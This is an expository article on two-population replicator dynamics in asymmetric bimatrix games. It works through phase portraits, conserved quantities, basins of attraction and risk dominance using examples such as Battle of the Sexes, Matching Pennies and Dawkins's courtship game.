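# Replicator dynamics in two-population asymmetric games: flows, basins of attraction and equilibria

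## What are two-population replicator dynamics?

Replicator dynamics are differential equations that describe how the mix of behaviours in a large population changes over time. Each member follows a strategy in an interaction that happens again and again, and earns a payoff that depends on what the other participants do. A strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. Biologists treat the payoff as reproductive success and the equations as a model of natural selection. Economists often treat the equations as a model of people who copy whoever is doing well. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, points out that the two interpretations can lead to identical equations.

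In the two-population version, the participants come in two kinds, such as buyers and sellers, males and females, or hosts and parasites. Each kind has its own strategies and payoffs, and its members interact only with members of the other kind. A buyer's payoff depends on what sellers currently do, and a seller's depends on what buyers do, so calculating the path of one population requires calculating the other's too.

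### The game

The underlying interaction is a *bimatrix game*, a two-player game whose payoffs are given by two matrices, A and B. The row player has n *pure strategies*, meaning definite courses of action, and the column player has m, so both matrices have n rows and m columns. When the row player uses strategy i and the column player uses strategy j, the row player receives a_ij, the entry in row i and column j of A, and the column player receives b_ij, the corresponding entry of B.

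Battle of the Sexes is the standard small example. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) call it "Bach or Stravinsky" in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. Two people want to go to a concert together, but the row player prefers Bach and the column player prefers Stravinsky. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column plays Bach | Column plays Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
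| **Row plays Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The game is *asymmetric*, meaning that the two roles have different payoffs. In the biological literature, "Battle of the Sexes" also refers to an unrelated game by Richard Dawkins about faithful and philandering males and "fast" and "coy" females. *The "Battle of the Sexes"* (Maynard Smith and Hofbauer, 1986) analyses Dawkins's game, which has no equilibrium in pure strategies, while the concert game has two.

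A *mixed strategy* is a list of probabilities, one for each pure strategy. The row player's list is x = (x_1, …, x_n) and the column player's is y = (y_1, …, y_m). The set of all such lists for one player is the *strategy simplex*, which is a line segment for two strategies and a triangle for three. Each player's expected payoff is a weighted average over the cells of the table. The row player's is x·Ay, the sum of x_i a_ij y_j over all i and j, and the column player's is x·By.

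A pair of strategies, pure or mixed, is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by switching alone. It is a *strict* Nash equilibrium if either player would lose by switching alone. (Bach, Bach) is strict because switching alone would reduce the row player's payoff from 3 to 0 and the column player's from 2 to 0. By the same reasoning, (Stravinsky, Stravinsky) is also strict.

The game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Let x now stand for the single probability that the row player picks Bach, and y for the probability that the column player does. The column player is indifferent between the concerts when 2x = 3(1 − x), which gives x = 3/5, and the row player is indifferent when 3y = 2(1 − y), which gives y = 2/5. Each player then expects 6/5, less than either pure equilibrium gives them. Wellman and colleagues mistakenly print the mixed equilibrium as (2/3, 1/3). At x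 = 2/3 the column player earns 4/3 from Bach and only 1 from Stravinsky, and so has no reason to mix. Mixed equilibria are never strict, because a player who mixes must earn the same from every strategy in the mixture and so loses nothing by shifting weight among them.

### From two players to two populations

The same lists of numbers can describe crowds. Replace the row player by a large population in which a share x_i of the members always plays row i, and the column player by a second large population in which a share y_j always plays column j. Members of the first population meet random members of the second, and never one another. The pair (x, y) is the *population state*. Nobody needs to randomise any more, yet the arithmetic is unchanged. A member of the first population who uses row i earns on average

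(Ay)_i = a_i1 y_1 + … + a_im y_m,

and the average over the whole first population is x·Ay. In the second population a user of column j earns (x·B)_j = x_1 b_1j + … + x_n b_nj, against an average of x·By.

One assumption now turns the game into a dynamical system. The growth rate of a strategy's share, meaning its change per unit of time divided by its present size, equals the strategy's payoff minus the average payoff in its own population. Written out, this is

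dx_i/dt = x_i [(Ay)_i − x·Ay]

dy_j/dt = y_j [(x·B)_j − x·By]

for every row i and every column j. These are the two-population replicator equations, in the form that Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, use. Some authors index the second matrix the other way round. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, for instance, writes b_ji for the column player's payoff, so his second equation contains (Bx)_j where the one above has (x·B)_j. Anyone who copies a matrix from one paper into another's formula without transposing it will be studying a different game.

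Taylor and Jonker (1978) show in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* that, for a single population, subtracting the average needs no separate justification. If n_i individuals use strategy i and their number grows at the rate r_i, the whole population N grows at the average rate r̄, weighted by the strategies' shares. By the quotient rule, the share n_i/N then changes at the rate (n_i/N)(r_i − r̄). So if payoff measures how fast the users of a strategy multiply, the subtraction follows from tracking shares instead of numbers, and a strategy can gain users but lose share because others grow faster. Imitation and some kinds of learning lead to the same equations. All of these derivations treat the shares as smooth functions of time, which, as Hofbauer and Sigmund note, requires either an infinitely large population or shares that are averages over many populations.

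If half of the row population and 80 per cent of the column population choose Bach in Battle of the Sexes, row members who choose Bach earn 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and those who choose Stravinsky earn 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Column members earn 2 × 0.5 = 1 from Bach and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from Stravinsky.

| Population | Strategy | Share | Payoff | Population's average | Change in share per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
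| Row | Bach | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | +0.50 |
| Row | Stravinsky | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.50 |
| Column | Bach | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.08 |
| Column | Stravinsky | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | +0.08 |

At first, the row population moves quickly towards Bach, while the column population, most of which is already there, drifts slowly away. After about 0.2 units of time, 60 per cent of the row population goes to Bach, and from then on Bach gives the higher payoff for the column population too. The column population's share of Bach-goers, which has fallen only from 0.80 to about 0.79, then starts to rise. A forecast based only on the initial payoffs would have been wrong for the column population, which is the practical reason for following the two equations together. Nashpy's *Asymmetric replicator dynamics*, a documentation page for a Python library, provides code that does this, with both matrices in the convention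 of this section.

### What the ratio of two shares reveals

The equations have a second form that is often easier to use. Take two strategies i and k that are both present in the first population and subtract the growth rate of one from that of the other. The average payoff cancels, which leaves

d/dt log(x_i/x_k) = (Ay)_i − (Ay)_k.

Within each population, the logarithm of the ratio of two strategies' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between the strategies' payoffs. For any two columns j and l in the second population, this difference is (x·B)_j − (x·B)_l. In the state computed above, the log ratio of Bach to Stravinsky rises at a rate of 2.4 − 0.4 = 2 in the row population and falls at a rate of 0.5 in the column population.

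The ratio form is equivalent to the original equation, because multiplying both sides by x_k and summing over all k recovers it. The left side reduces to the growth rate of strategy i, since the shares always total one and their changes therefore sum to zero. The right side becomes strategy i's payoff minus the average payoff.

Payoffs in a finite game are bounded, so the logarithm of the ratio of two shares changes at a bounded rate. A share that starts above zero can therefore approach zero but never reach it. A share that starts at zero stays there, because dx_i/dt contains x_i as a factor. Hofbauer describes this in biological terms as "no mutations". If no seller offers a warranty at the start, no seller in the model ever will, however profitable warranties would be.

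It also follows that adding a constant to any column of A, or to any row of B, does not change how the shares move, because the added payoff depends only on what the other side does. Suppose every member of the row population receives a bonus of 10 whenever the partner goes to Bach, which adds 10 to both entries in the first column of A. In the state above, the row population's payoffs rise from 2.4 and 0.4 to 10.4 and 8.4, but the difference is still 2, so the shares move exactly as before. A bonus of 10 for choosing Bach, whatever the partner does, would be added to a row of A instead, and it would make Bach the better choice against every partner.

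Doubling both players' payoffs makes the dynamics run twice as fast but changes nothing else. Doubling only the row player's payoff matrix A speeds up the row population but not the column population. This changes the shape of the trajectories but leaves the Nash equilibria where they are.

### Words for the motion

The *state space* is the set of all population states. With two strategies on each side, it is a square, with the first population's share x on the horizontal axis and the second population's share y on the vertical axis. With three on each side, it is the product of two triangles, which has four dimensions. In general, with n strategies on one side and m on the other, it has n + m − 2 dimensions. The equations give a direction and speed of motion at every point in this space. The resulting motion from all starting states is the *flow*, and the path from one starting state is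 a *trajectory*.

A *rest point* is a state at which no share changes. This happens exactly when, within each population, all the strategies in use earn the same. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do other states. In Battle of the Sexes, one such state has the whole row population going to Bach and the whole column population going to Stravinsky. Everyone earns 0, and each population uses only one strategy, which therefore earns the population's average, so no share changes. Yet any row member who went to Stravinsky would earn 2, and so would any column member who went to Bach. The state persists only because nobody does either. If 1 per cent of each population deviates, the row population's deviators earn 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 against 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 for the majority, so their share grows and the state does not last. The game has five rest points, the four corners of the square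 and the mixed equilibrium, and three of them are Nash equilibria. A rest point is a Nash equilibrium if no absent strategy would earn more than the strategies in use. An *interior* rest point, at which both populations use all their strategies, is therefore always a Nash equilibrium.

A rest point is *Lyapunov stable* if trajectories that start near it stay near it. If they also converge to it, it is *asymptotically stable*. An *attractor* is a minimal set of states to which all trajectories starting near it converge. It may be a single rest point or, in other dynamical systems, a closed loop or something more complicated. The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of starting states whose trajectories converge to it, and the boundary between two basins is a *separatrix*. In Battle of the Sexes, the two strict equilibria are attractors, and the starting shares determine which one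 the populations reach.

### Where the equations came from

The one-population equation grew out of the study of animal conflict. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a small group of deviants cannot invade once everybody uses it. Their definition described a resting state but not how a population reaches it. Taylor and Jonker added these dynamics in 1978, with the derivation from population growth given above. Sigmund (1984), in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, finds similar, older equations in the population genetics of the 1930s and in Manfred Eigen's work on self-replicating molecules. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund gave the equations their name in 1983, borrowing "replicator" from Dawkins.

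Taylor's *Evolutionarily stable strategies with two types of player*, published a year after his paper with Jonker, extended the static definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy to games in which a strategy's fitness depends on the strategy mix of both types. Its example is mate desertion by males and females. The coupled equations in their present form date from 1981. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) began a series of three papers with *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, which treats contests within one population. In the second paper, Schuster, Sigmund and Hofbauer (1981) treated contests between two animal populations without self-interaction, and the third paper added contests within each population. In a separate 1981 article, Schuster and Sigmund applied the two-population equations to Dawkins's game of coy females and philandering males.

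### Why one population playing itself is a different system

When a single population plays a symmetric game against itself, the equation is dx_i/dt = x_i [(Ax)_i − x·Ax], which has the form of the first of the two coupled equations with y replaced by x. In one population, a strategy that spreads changes the payoffs of its own users because they meet one another more often. In the two-population system, the payoff (Ay)_i does not contain x, so a strategy that spreads among the row players affects its own payoff only through the column players' response.

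Battle of the Sexes shows the difference once its strategies are renamed. A player who goes to their own favourite concert "insists", and one who goes to their partner's favourite "concedes". For either player, insisting against a partner who concedes gives a payoff of 3, conceding to a partner who insists gives 2, and the other two combinations give 0. The roles are now interchangeable, so one population can also play the game against itself. If a share x of it insists, insisting has an expected payoff of 3(1 − x) and conceding has 2x, so the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3 − 5x). Insisters gain share below 3/5 and lose share above it, so any mixed population settles at 60 per cent insisters.

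With two separate populations, 60 per cent insisters on each side is still a rest point, and it is the mixed equilibrium found earlier. If the share of insisters in the row population rises to 70 per cent, the row population's payoffs don't change at first, because they depend only on the column population. In the column population, conceding now pays 1.4 and insisting only 0.9, so more members concede. That makes insisting more profitable for the row population, so its share of insisters grows further, until the row population always insists and the column population always concedes.

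## What can happen when each population has two strategies?

With two strategies in each population, the state space is a unit square. Its coordinates are x, the share of the row population that uses row 1, and y, the share of the column population that uses column 1. In the last example, the insisters' move away from 60 per cent traced a path across this square.

### From eight payoffs to four numbers

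The ratio form of the equations gives the quickest derivation. The logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes at a rate equal to the payoff of row 1 minus the payoff of row 2, and by the chain rule that rate also equals (dx/dt)/[x(1 − x)]. So

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a11 y + a12(1 − y) − a21 y − a22(1 − y)].

The eight payoffs enter only through four differences:

a1 = a11 − a21, a2 = a22 − a12, b1 = b11 − b12, b2 = b22 − b21.

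The number a1 is what a row member gains by playing row 1 instead of row 2 against column 1, and a2 is what the same member gains by playing row 2 instead of row 1 against column 2. The numbers b1 and b2 are the corresponding gains for a column member who faces row 1 and row 2. All four measure how much it pays to match the number of the other side's strategy, and a negative value means that it pays to mismatch. In these terms the whole system is

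dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a1 + a2)y − a2]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[(b1 + b2)x − b2].

Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, apply the same reduction to the payoff table. They write every two-by-two game with the pairs (a1, b1) and (a2, b2) on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is valid because adding a constant to a column of A or a row of B does not change the flow. Bastos, Buzzi and Santana (2022), in *Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Cubic Vector Fields*, derive the same two equations from the original four, but index the second matrix from the column player's side, so their b12 is b21 here.

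Both shares stand still in the interior of the square only where both square brackets vanish, at

x* = b2/(b1 + b2), y* = a2/(a1 + a2).

The row population's resting share depends on the column player's payoffs, and vice versa, because x* is the mixture that makes column members indifferent between their two strategies. The resting point lies inside the square only if a1 and a2 have the same sign and b1 and b2 do too. Otherwise, at least one of the formulas gives a value that is not strictly between 0 and 1, or is undefined.

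### How to read the square

A *phase portrait* is a drawing of the flow on this square. The four corners are the four pure outcomes, and all of them are rest points. On each edge, one population uses a single strategy. A trajectory that starts on an edge stays there, since absent strategies never appear, and the signs of the four numbers determine its direction. On the top edge, where every column member uses column 1, x rises if a1 is positive. On the bottom edge, x falls if a2 is positive. On the right edge, where every row member uses row 1, y rises if b1 is positive, and on the left edge, y falls if b2 is positive. A corner is a strict Nash equilibrium when the arrows on both adjoining edges point into it.

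Inside the square, x(1 − x) is always positive, so the sign of dx/dt depends only on y. The row population therefore stops changing along the horizontal line y = y*, and the column population stops changing along the vertical line x = x*. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) point out in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* that these lines cut the square into rectangles, and that neither share can reverse direction within a rectangle. Drawing the two lines and one arrow in each rectangle usually shows where play is heading, unless the arrows circle the crossing point, because arrows alone can't distinguish a closed loop from a spiral.

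Eigenvalues add speeds to the picture. Close to a rest point the equations are nearly linear, and small displacements change in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of the linear approximation. Negative eigenvalues pull trajectories in, positive ones push them away, and a purely imaginary pair makes them rotate. At a corner, the two eigenvalues are the payoff gains that the first deviant in each population would make. At (1, 1), for instance, they are −a1 and −b1. At the interior rest point the two eigenvalues satisfy

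λ² = a1 a2 b1 b2 / [(a1 + a2)(b1 + b2)].

If the right side is positive, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, so the point is a *saddle*, which attracts along one direction and repels along another. If the right side is negative, both eigenvalues are imaginary. No choice of payoffs makes both eigenvalues negative, so the interior point is never an attractor. A later section explains the general reason.

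### The generic cases

If none of the four numbers is zero, there are sixteen possible sign patterns, and they produce only a few kinds of flow.

| Signs | Patterns | Nash equilibria | Where interior play goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 differ, b1 and b2 differ (both populations have a dominant strategy) | 4 | One, pure | To a single corner |
| Only one of the two pairs differs in sign (one population has a dominant strategy) | 8 | One, pure | To a single corner |
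| All four signs agree | 2 | Two pure, one mixed | To one of two opposite corners, except from the separatrix |
| a1 and a2 share one sign, b1 and b2 the other | 2 | One, mixed | Round a closed loop for ever |

A strategy is *dominant* if it earns more than the alternative whatever the other side does. When a1 is positive and a2 negative, row 1 is dominant and x rises at every interior state. The column population may have no dominant strategy, and it may at first move towards the column that does worse against row 1, while row 2 is still common. Once x passes x*, the column population turns towards its best reply to row 1, and play settles in that corner. Szabó and Fáth put games where one population has a dominant strategy and games where both do into one "Corner Class", since they differ only in whether a population can reverse direction on the way.

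Hofbauer and Sigmund list three outcomes for one population with two strategies: one strategy takes over, the two coexist stably, or the starting shares determine which one wins. The table of two-population outcomes includes loops but not stable coexistence.

### Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player cooperates or defects. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2017), in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games*, use the standard payoffs: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. With cooperation as strategy 1 for both players, a1 = b1 = −2 and a2 = b2 = 1, so

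dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + y), dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(1 + x).

The share of cooperators falls in both populations at every interior state. Each share falls faster when more of the other population cooperates, because switching from cooperation to defection gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The eigenvalues are −1 and −1 at mutual defection and 2 and 2 at mutual cooperation. At the two corners where one population cooperates and the other defects, they are 1 and −2, so these corners are saddles. The formula for the interior rest point gives (−1, −1), which lies outside the unit square.

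Tuyls and colleagues plot this flow with the shares of defectors on the axes, and every trajectory in their plot ends at mutual defection. This holds when each population starts with both cooperators and defectors. If only the column population starts with defectors, the equations can't introduce any into the row population, and play ends with row members cooperating and column members defecting. Adding a single defector to the row population would then move play to mutual defection.

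### Battle of the Sexes

The concert game has a1 = 3, a2 = 2, b1 = 2 and b2 = 3, with x and y as the shares that go to Bach. The equations become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5y − 2), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(5x − 3),

and the interior rest point is (3/5, 2/5), the mixed equilibrium found earlier. There x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) both equal 0.24. A small rise in y therefore pushes x up at 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 times its size, and a small rise in x does the same to y. The eigenvalues are 1.2 and −1.2. If both populations shift slightly towards the same concert, the shift grows like e^(1.2t). If they shift by equal amounts in opposite directions, it dies away at the same rate.

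The two corners where the populations go to the same concert are attractors, with eigenvalues −3 and −2. The two mismatched corners repel in every direction. The separatrix runs from one mismatched corner to the other through the saddle, and in this game it is the diagonal y = 1 − x. On that line, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3 − 5x) and dy/dt = −dx/dt, so a trajectory that starts on the diagonal stays on it.

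On the diagonal x + y = 1, both populations have the same share of insisters, so the earlier one-population equation holds and play moves to the saddle. If the shares differ, play goes to Bach when x + y is above one and to Stravinsky when it is below. The two basins are the same size here, but unequal payoffs generally bend the separatrix, which the next section covers.

The same phase portrait appears in very different settings. Szabó and Fáth describe a territorial contest in which each animal either fights (Hawk) or gives way (Dove). In one population, a mixture of Hawks and Doves is stable. If the animals are instead divided into owners and intruders, and owners meet only intruders, the mixture becomes a saddle. The stable outcomes are then that all owners fight and all intruders give way, or the reverse. All four numbers are negative in this game, but swapping the names of the intruders'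 two strategies makes them all positive.

Bastos and colleagues analyse a model of corruption by Accinelli and co-workers. Officials either take bribes or don't, and members of the government either take a cut or punish the officials. For officials, a2 is the fine minus the bribe, and a1 is the part of the bribe they keep plus the payment honest officials must make to a corrupt government to hold their posts. If corruption in each group makes corruption the better choice in the other, all four numbers are positive, and almost every starting state leads to either no corruption or complete corruption. The threshold y*, the share of corrupt government members above which taking bribes pays, rises with the fine if the other amounts stay fixed. The model has no stable middle level of corruption, a strong prediction that depends on payoffs staying constant as corruption spreads. In a variant where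 voters grow less tolerant as corruption rises, corruption rises and falls in cycles.

### The conserved quantity

Dividing dy/dt by dx/dt eliminates time and gives the slope of a trajectory at each point. All the terms in x can then go on one side and all the terms in y on the other:

[b1/(1 − x) − b2/x] dx = [a1/(1 − y) − a2/y] dy.

Integrating both sides shows that

H = b2 log x + b1 log(1 − x) − a2 log y − a1 log(1 − y)

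keeps its starting value along every interior trajectory. This is a conserved quantity, and Hofbauer treats it as the energy of a mechanical system. The trajectories are its contour lines, just as walkers who never climb or descend follow the contours of a hill.

The shape of H determines whether the rest point is a saddle or is surrounded by closed loops. The part of H that depends on x is a hill with its top at x* if b1 and b2 are positive, and a valley with its bottom at x* if they are negative. The part that depends on y is a valley around y* if a1 and a2 are positive, and a hill if they are negative. When all four signs agree, H is a hill in one direction and a valley in the other, so the contours near the rest point look like those around a mountain pass. When the a's and the b's have opposite signs, H is a single hill or valley over the whole square, and every contour is a closed loop.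 The imaginary eigenvalues alone can't establish this, because the full equations could spiral slowly even though their linear approximation rotates.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every interior trajectory converges to the corner where both populations defect. H can still be conserved because it has no definite value at that corner, where contours of every value meet. Because H is conserved, the ratio of x/(1 − x)² to y/(1 − y)² stays constant. If 90 per cent of the row population and 50 per cent of the column population cooperate at the start, these two quantities are 90 and 2, so their ratio is 45. As both cooperating shares tend to zero, the row population's share therefore approaches 45 times the column population's.

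With more strategies such a quantity exists only for special games, which a later section describes.

### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. So a1 = a2 = 2 and b1 = b2 = −2, and

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x).

The rest point is (1/2, 1/2), with eigenvalues i and −i. Dividing H by −2 and taking exponentials gives a simpler conserved quantity, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y). It equals 1/16 at the centre and zero on the edges, and each value in between corresponds to one closed loop.

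Suppose that half of the row population and 90 per cent of the column population show heads. Row members do better by matching, so their share of heads rises. Once it exceeds half, column members do better with tails, and their share of heads falls. The shares of heads, written as (row, column), pass through (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) before returning to (0.5, 0.9), so both swing between 10 and 90 per cent. The swings never die out, because their size depends only on the starting state.

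Small loops take about 2π, or 6.3, units of time. The loop on which shares range from 10 to 90 per cent takes 8.0, and one on which they range from 1 to 99 per cent takes 12.1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the period grows without bound towards the edge of the square. Movement is slow near the corners, where one strategy in each population is so rare that even a large payoff advantage adds little to its share.

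The mixed equilibrium gives the average state over each of these loops. After a full circuit, log[x/(1 − x)] returns to its starting value, so its rate of change, (a1 + a2)y − a2, must average zero. The average of y is therefore y*, and the same argument gives x* for x. Long-run averages would put both populations at one half, which could wrongly suggest that they had settled there.

Changing the payoffs a little moves the centre of the loops but does not break them. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, changing the law of motion, for example by adding noise or gradual forgetting, can break them, and trajectories may then spiral in or out. Numerical errors have a similar effect. Hofbauer advises against the usual equation solvers for this system because they ignore its conserved quantities. The simplest, Euler's method, takes short straight steps along the current direction, so its loops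 slowly widen. He proposes updating the two populations in turn instead, which keeps the orbits on smooth closed curves in his simulations of a two-strategy game.

### Dawkins's courtship game

The best-known biological example of such a cycle is Richard Dawkins's game of parental care. *Non-Payoff Monotonic Dynamics in an Evolutionary Game of Courtship* (2015) attributes the conflict between the sexes to females producing few, large gametes and males producing many small ones, so males can more easily desert and mate again. Males are either faithful or philandering. Females are either coy, demanding a long courtship to protect themselves, or fast.

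Cressman and Křivan (2020) give Dawkins's numbers in *Reducing courtship time promotes marital bliss*. Each parent gains 15 from offspring. Raising them reduces the parents' combined payoff by 20. A faithful male bears half of this reduction, while a philanderer leaves all of it to the female. A long courtship reduces each partner's payoff by 3. A philanderer will not court, so he and a coy female never mate. The male's payoff comes first in each cell.

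| | Coy female | Fast female |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful male** | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| **Philandering male** | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

In each pure outcome, one sex can do better by switching strategy. When males are faithful, a fast female skips courtship and earns 5, while a coy one earns 2. Once females are fast, a philanderer earns 15 and a faithful male earns 5. When males are philanderers, a coy female earns 0 and a fast one −5, so coyness spreads. Once females are coy again, a faithful male earns 2 and a philanderer earns 0, so faithfulness spreads and the original state returns.

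With faithful and coy as the first strategies, a1 = 2, a2 = 10, b1 = −3 and b2 = −5. At the interior rest point, 5/8 of the males are faithful and 5/6 of the females are coy. Its eigenvalues are about ±1.77i, and small cycles around it last about 3.6 units of time. Every male there earns 2.5 and every female 1.25, whereas each would earn 5 if faithful males met only fast females. Hofbauer compares the motion to the classical predator-prey equations, in which a rise in one population also leads to a delayed decline in the other.

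Whether the populations cycle depends on the value of offspring, B. With the other parameters unchanged, a1 = B − 13, a2 = 10, b1 = −3 and b2 = B − 20, so the populations cycle only if B is between 13 and 20. If B is below 13, philandering is dominant for males, females respond by being coy, and the population ends in a state where nobody mates, which Cressman and Křivan regard as a questionable consequence of the model. If B is above 20, being fast is dominant for females, and males respond by philandering.

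Biological assumptions matter as much as the payoff values. Maynard Smith and Hofbauer object that the equations implicitly assume that males and females reproduce asexually. They built a version in which one gene influences male behaviour, another influences female behaviour, and generations do not overlap. In this version, nearby play approaches one particular closed curve, a *limit cycle*, whereas in the original equations the loop depends on the starting state. Cressman and Křivan instead count courtship and child care as time lost, so the number of females free to mate depends on what the males do. If courtship is short enough, their model has a stable mixed equilibrium, which is impossible in a bimatrix game because its payoffs are constant.

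Cressman and Křivan also call this game the "battle of the sexes", but it differs from the concert game of the same name. This game produces endless cycles, whereas the concert game has two stable outcomes, so a theorem or simulation about one does not carry over to the other.

### When one of the four numbers is zero

The threshold values of B are examples of *degenerate* games, in which at least one of the four numbers vanishes. At B = 13, a1 is zero, and a male among coy females earns nothing whether he is faithful or not. The upper edge of the square, where all females are coy, then consists entirely of rest points. Those with at most 70 per cent faithful males are Nash equilibria, and each interior trajectory converges to one of them, which one depending on its start. (Cressman and Křivan print the limit as 30 per cent, which is actually the smallest share of philanderers.)

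In Szabó and Fáth's example, the Chain Store game, a competitor stays out of a market or enters it, and the incumbent firm accommodates or fights. If the competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 4, whichever policy the incumbent has. If the competitor enters, each gets 2 when the incumbent accommodates and −4 when it fights. Here b1 = 0 because the incumbent's two policies earn the same when no competitor enters.

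With x as the share of competitors who stay out and y as the share of incumbents who accommodate,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4 − 6y), dy/dt = 6y(1 − y)(1 − x).

Accommodation spreads as long as some competitors enter, but more slowly as entry becomes rarer. From some starting states, competitors stop entering before the accommodating share reaches 2/3, and play settles with incumbents still prepared to fight. Fighting would give them a payoff 6 lower than accommodating, but no one is entering for them to fight. From other starting states, the accommodating share reaches 2/3 before entry dies out, and every competitor ends up entering.

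## How large is each equilibrium's basin of attraction?

In a coordination game, the starting strategy shares determine which strict equilibrium the populations reach, and the area of a basin is the fraction of starting states that lead to its equilibrium. With two strategies in each population, the conserved quantity H from the previous section gives the exact boundary between the basins.

### Finding the separatrix

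H is constant along each trajectory, and trajectories on the separatrix converge to the saddle (x*, y*), so the separatrix satisfies H(x, y) = H(x*, y*). The trajectories that leave the saddle satisfy the same equation, so the equation gives two curves through the saddle. The separatrix is the incoming, or *stable*, curve, which falls from the top left corner of the square to the bottom right. The outgoing curve joins the two attractors, at the bottom left and top right corners.

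In Battle of the Sexes the equation becomes x³(1 − x)² = y²(1 − y)³. The diagonal y = 1 − x, found earlier, satisfies it, so the basin of attraction for each concert covers half the square.

A rearrangement of the equation explains what the boundary balances. Let

D₁(x) = x* log(x*/x) + (1 − x*) log[(1 − x*)/(1 − x)],

and let D₂(y) be the same expression with y and y*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero at the saddle's share and grows on both sides of it. On the separatrix,

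(a1 + a2) D₂(y) = (b1 + b2) D₁(x).

Play goes to the first equilibrium, where everyone uses strategy 1, if both shares lie above the saddle's values, and to the second if both lie below. In the other two rectangles the populations move in opposite directions. When x is below x* and y is above y*, the row population moves towards strategy 1 while the column population moves away from it, and play reaches the first equilibrium if the left side of the equation is larger. When x is above x* and y is below y*, play reaches the first equilibrium if the right side is larger. The sums a1 + a2 and b1 + b2 act as the payoff scales of the two populations.

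### A game with a curved separatrix

Suppose that both players get nothing when their strategies differ. If both use strategy 1, the row player gets 4 and the column player gets 1, and if both use strategy 2, each gets 1. In matrix form, A = diag(4, 1) and B = diag(1, 1). The saddle is at (1/2, 1/5), since one column member in five playing column 1 is enough to make row 1 worthwhile. Setting H to its value there gives

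x(1 − x) = y(1 − y)⁴ / 0.32768.

For each y this is a quadratic equation in x. The root on the separatrix is above 1/2 when y is below 1/5, and below 1/2 when y is above 1/5. Integrating this root numerically over y shows that the first equilibrium's basin covers 0.760 of the square and the second's covers 0.240.

In one starting state in the contested part of the square, 30 per cent of the row population and 40 per cent of the column population use strategy 1. Row members earn 1.6 from row 1 and 0.6 from row 2, so x rises. Column members earn 0.3 from column 1 and 0.7 from column 2, so y falls. The outcome depends on whether x reaches 1/2 before y drops to 1/5. The weighted distance to the threshold is 0.17 for the row population and 0.46 for the column population, so x reaches 1/2 first and play converges to the first equilibrium.

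### Why relative speed matters

Multiplying A by a positive number k makes the row population move k times as fast and leaves the equilibria in place. It also raises the right-hand side of the separatrix equation, divided by its value at the saddle, to the power k, which bends the boundary between the basins.

| Row population's speed, k | Share of the square that leads to the first equilibrium |
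|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 |
| 1 | 0.760 |
| 10 | 0.795 |
| growing without limit | 0.800 |

The two limits differ because a different population adjusts first in each. A very fast row population settles on its best reply to the starting value of y before y has changed much. It chooses row 1 whenever y starts above 1/5, and the column population then follows, so the basin fills the top four fifths of the square. If the row population is very slow, the column population adjusts first and chooses column 1 whenever x starts above 1/2, so the basin is the right half. In any two-by-two coordination game, the area of the first equilibrium's basin tends to 1 − y* when the row population is much faster and to 1 − x* when it is much slower.

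The state with shares of 30 and 40 per cent switches to the other basin of attraction when the speed k falls below about 0.38, because y then drops to 1/5 before x reaches 1/2.

The relative speed at which two biological populations adapt can be measured, for example by comparing the generation times of a parasite and its host. It is harder to determine when the payoffs are economic. Classical game theory lets each player's payoffs have their own unit, and changing one player's unit does not change the equilibria. Basin areas do depend on that unit, so a modeller who computes them is making a claim, perhaps unintentionally, about how fast each side adapts.

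### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a different way to choose between two strict equilibria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. The *risk dominant* equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. The first equilibrium therefore risk-dominates the second if a1 b1 > a2 b2, which is equivalent to x* + y* < 1. In the game with the curved separatrix the products are 4 and 1, so the first equilibrium is risk dominant. In Battle of the Sexes both products are 6, so neither equilibrium is risk dominant, and the two basins are also equal in size.

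Multiplying A by k multiplies both products by k, so it never changes which equilibrium is risk dominant. It does change the basins, so the risk-dominant equilibrium doesn't always have the larger one. It does if the payoff scales are equal, a1 + a2 = b1 + b2. With equal scales and x* + y* = 1, the separatrix is the diagonal, as in Battle of the Sexes. Lowering y* from there makes row 1 more attractive at every state, so it can only enlarge the first basin. Symmetric two-by-two games have equal scales, so their risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin. The first equilibrium also attracts more than half the square, at any relative speed, if x* and y* are both below 1/2.

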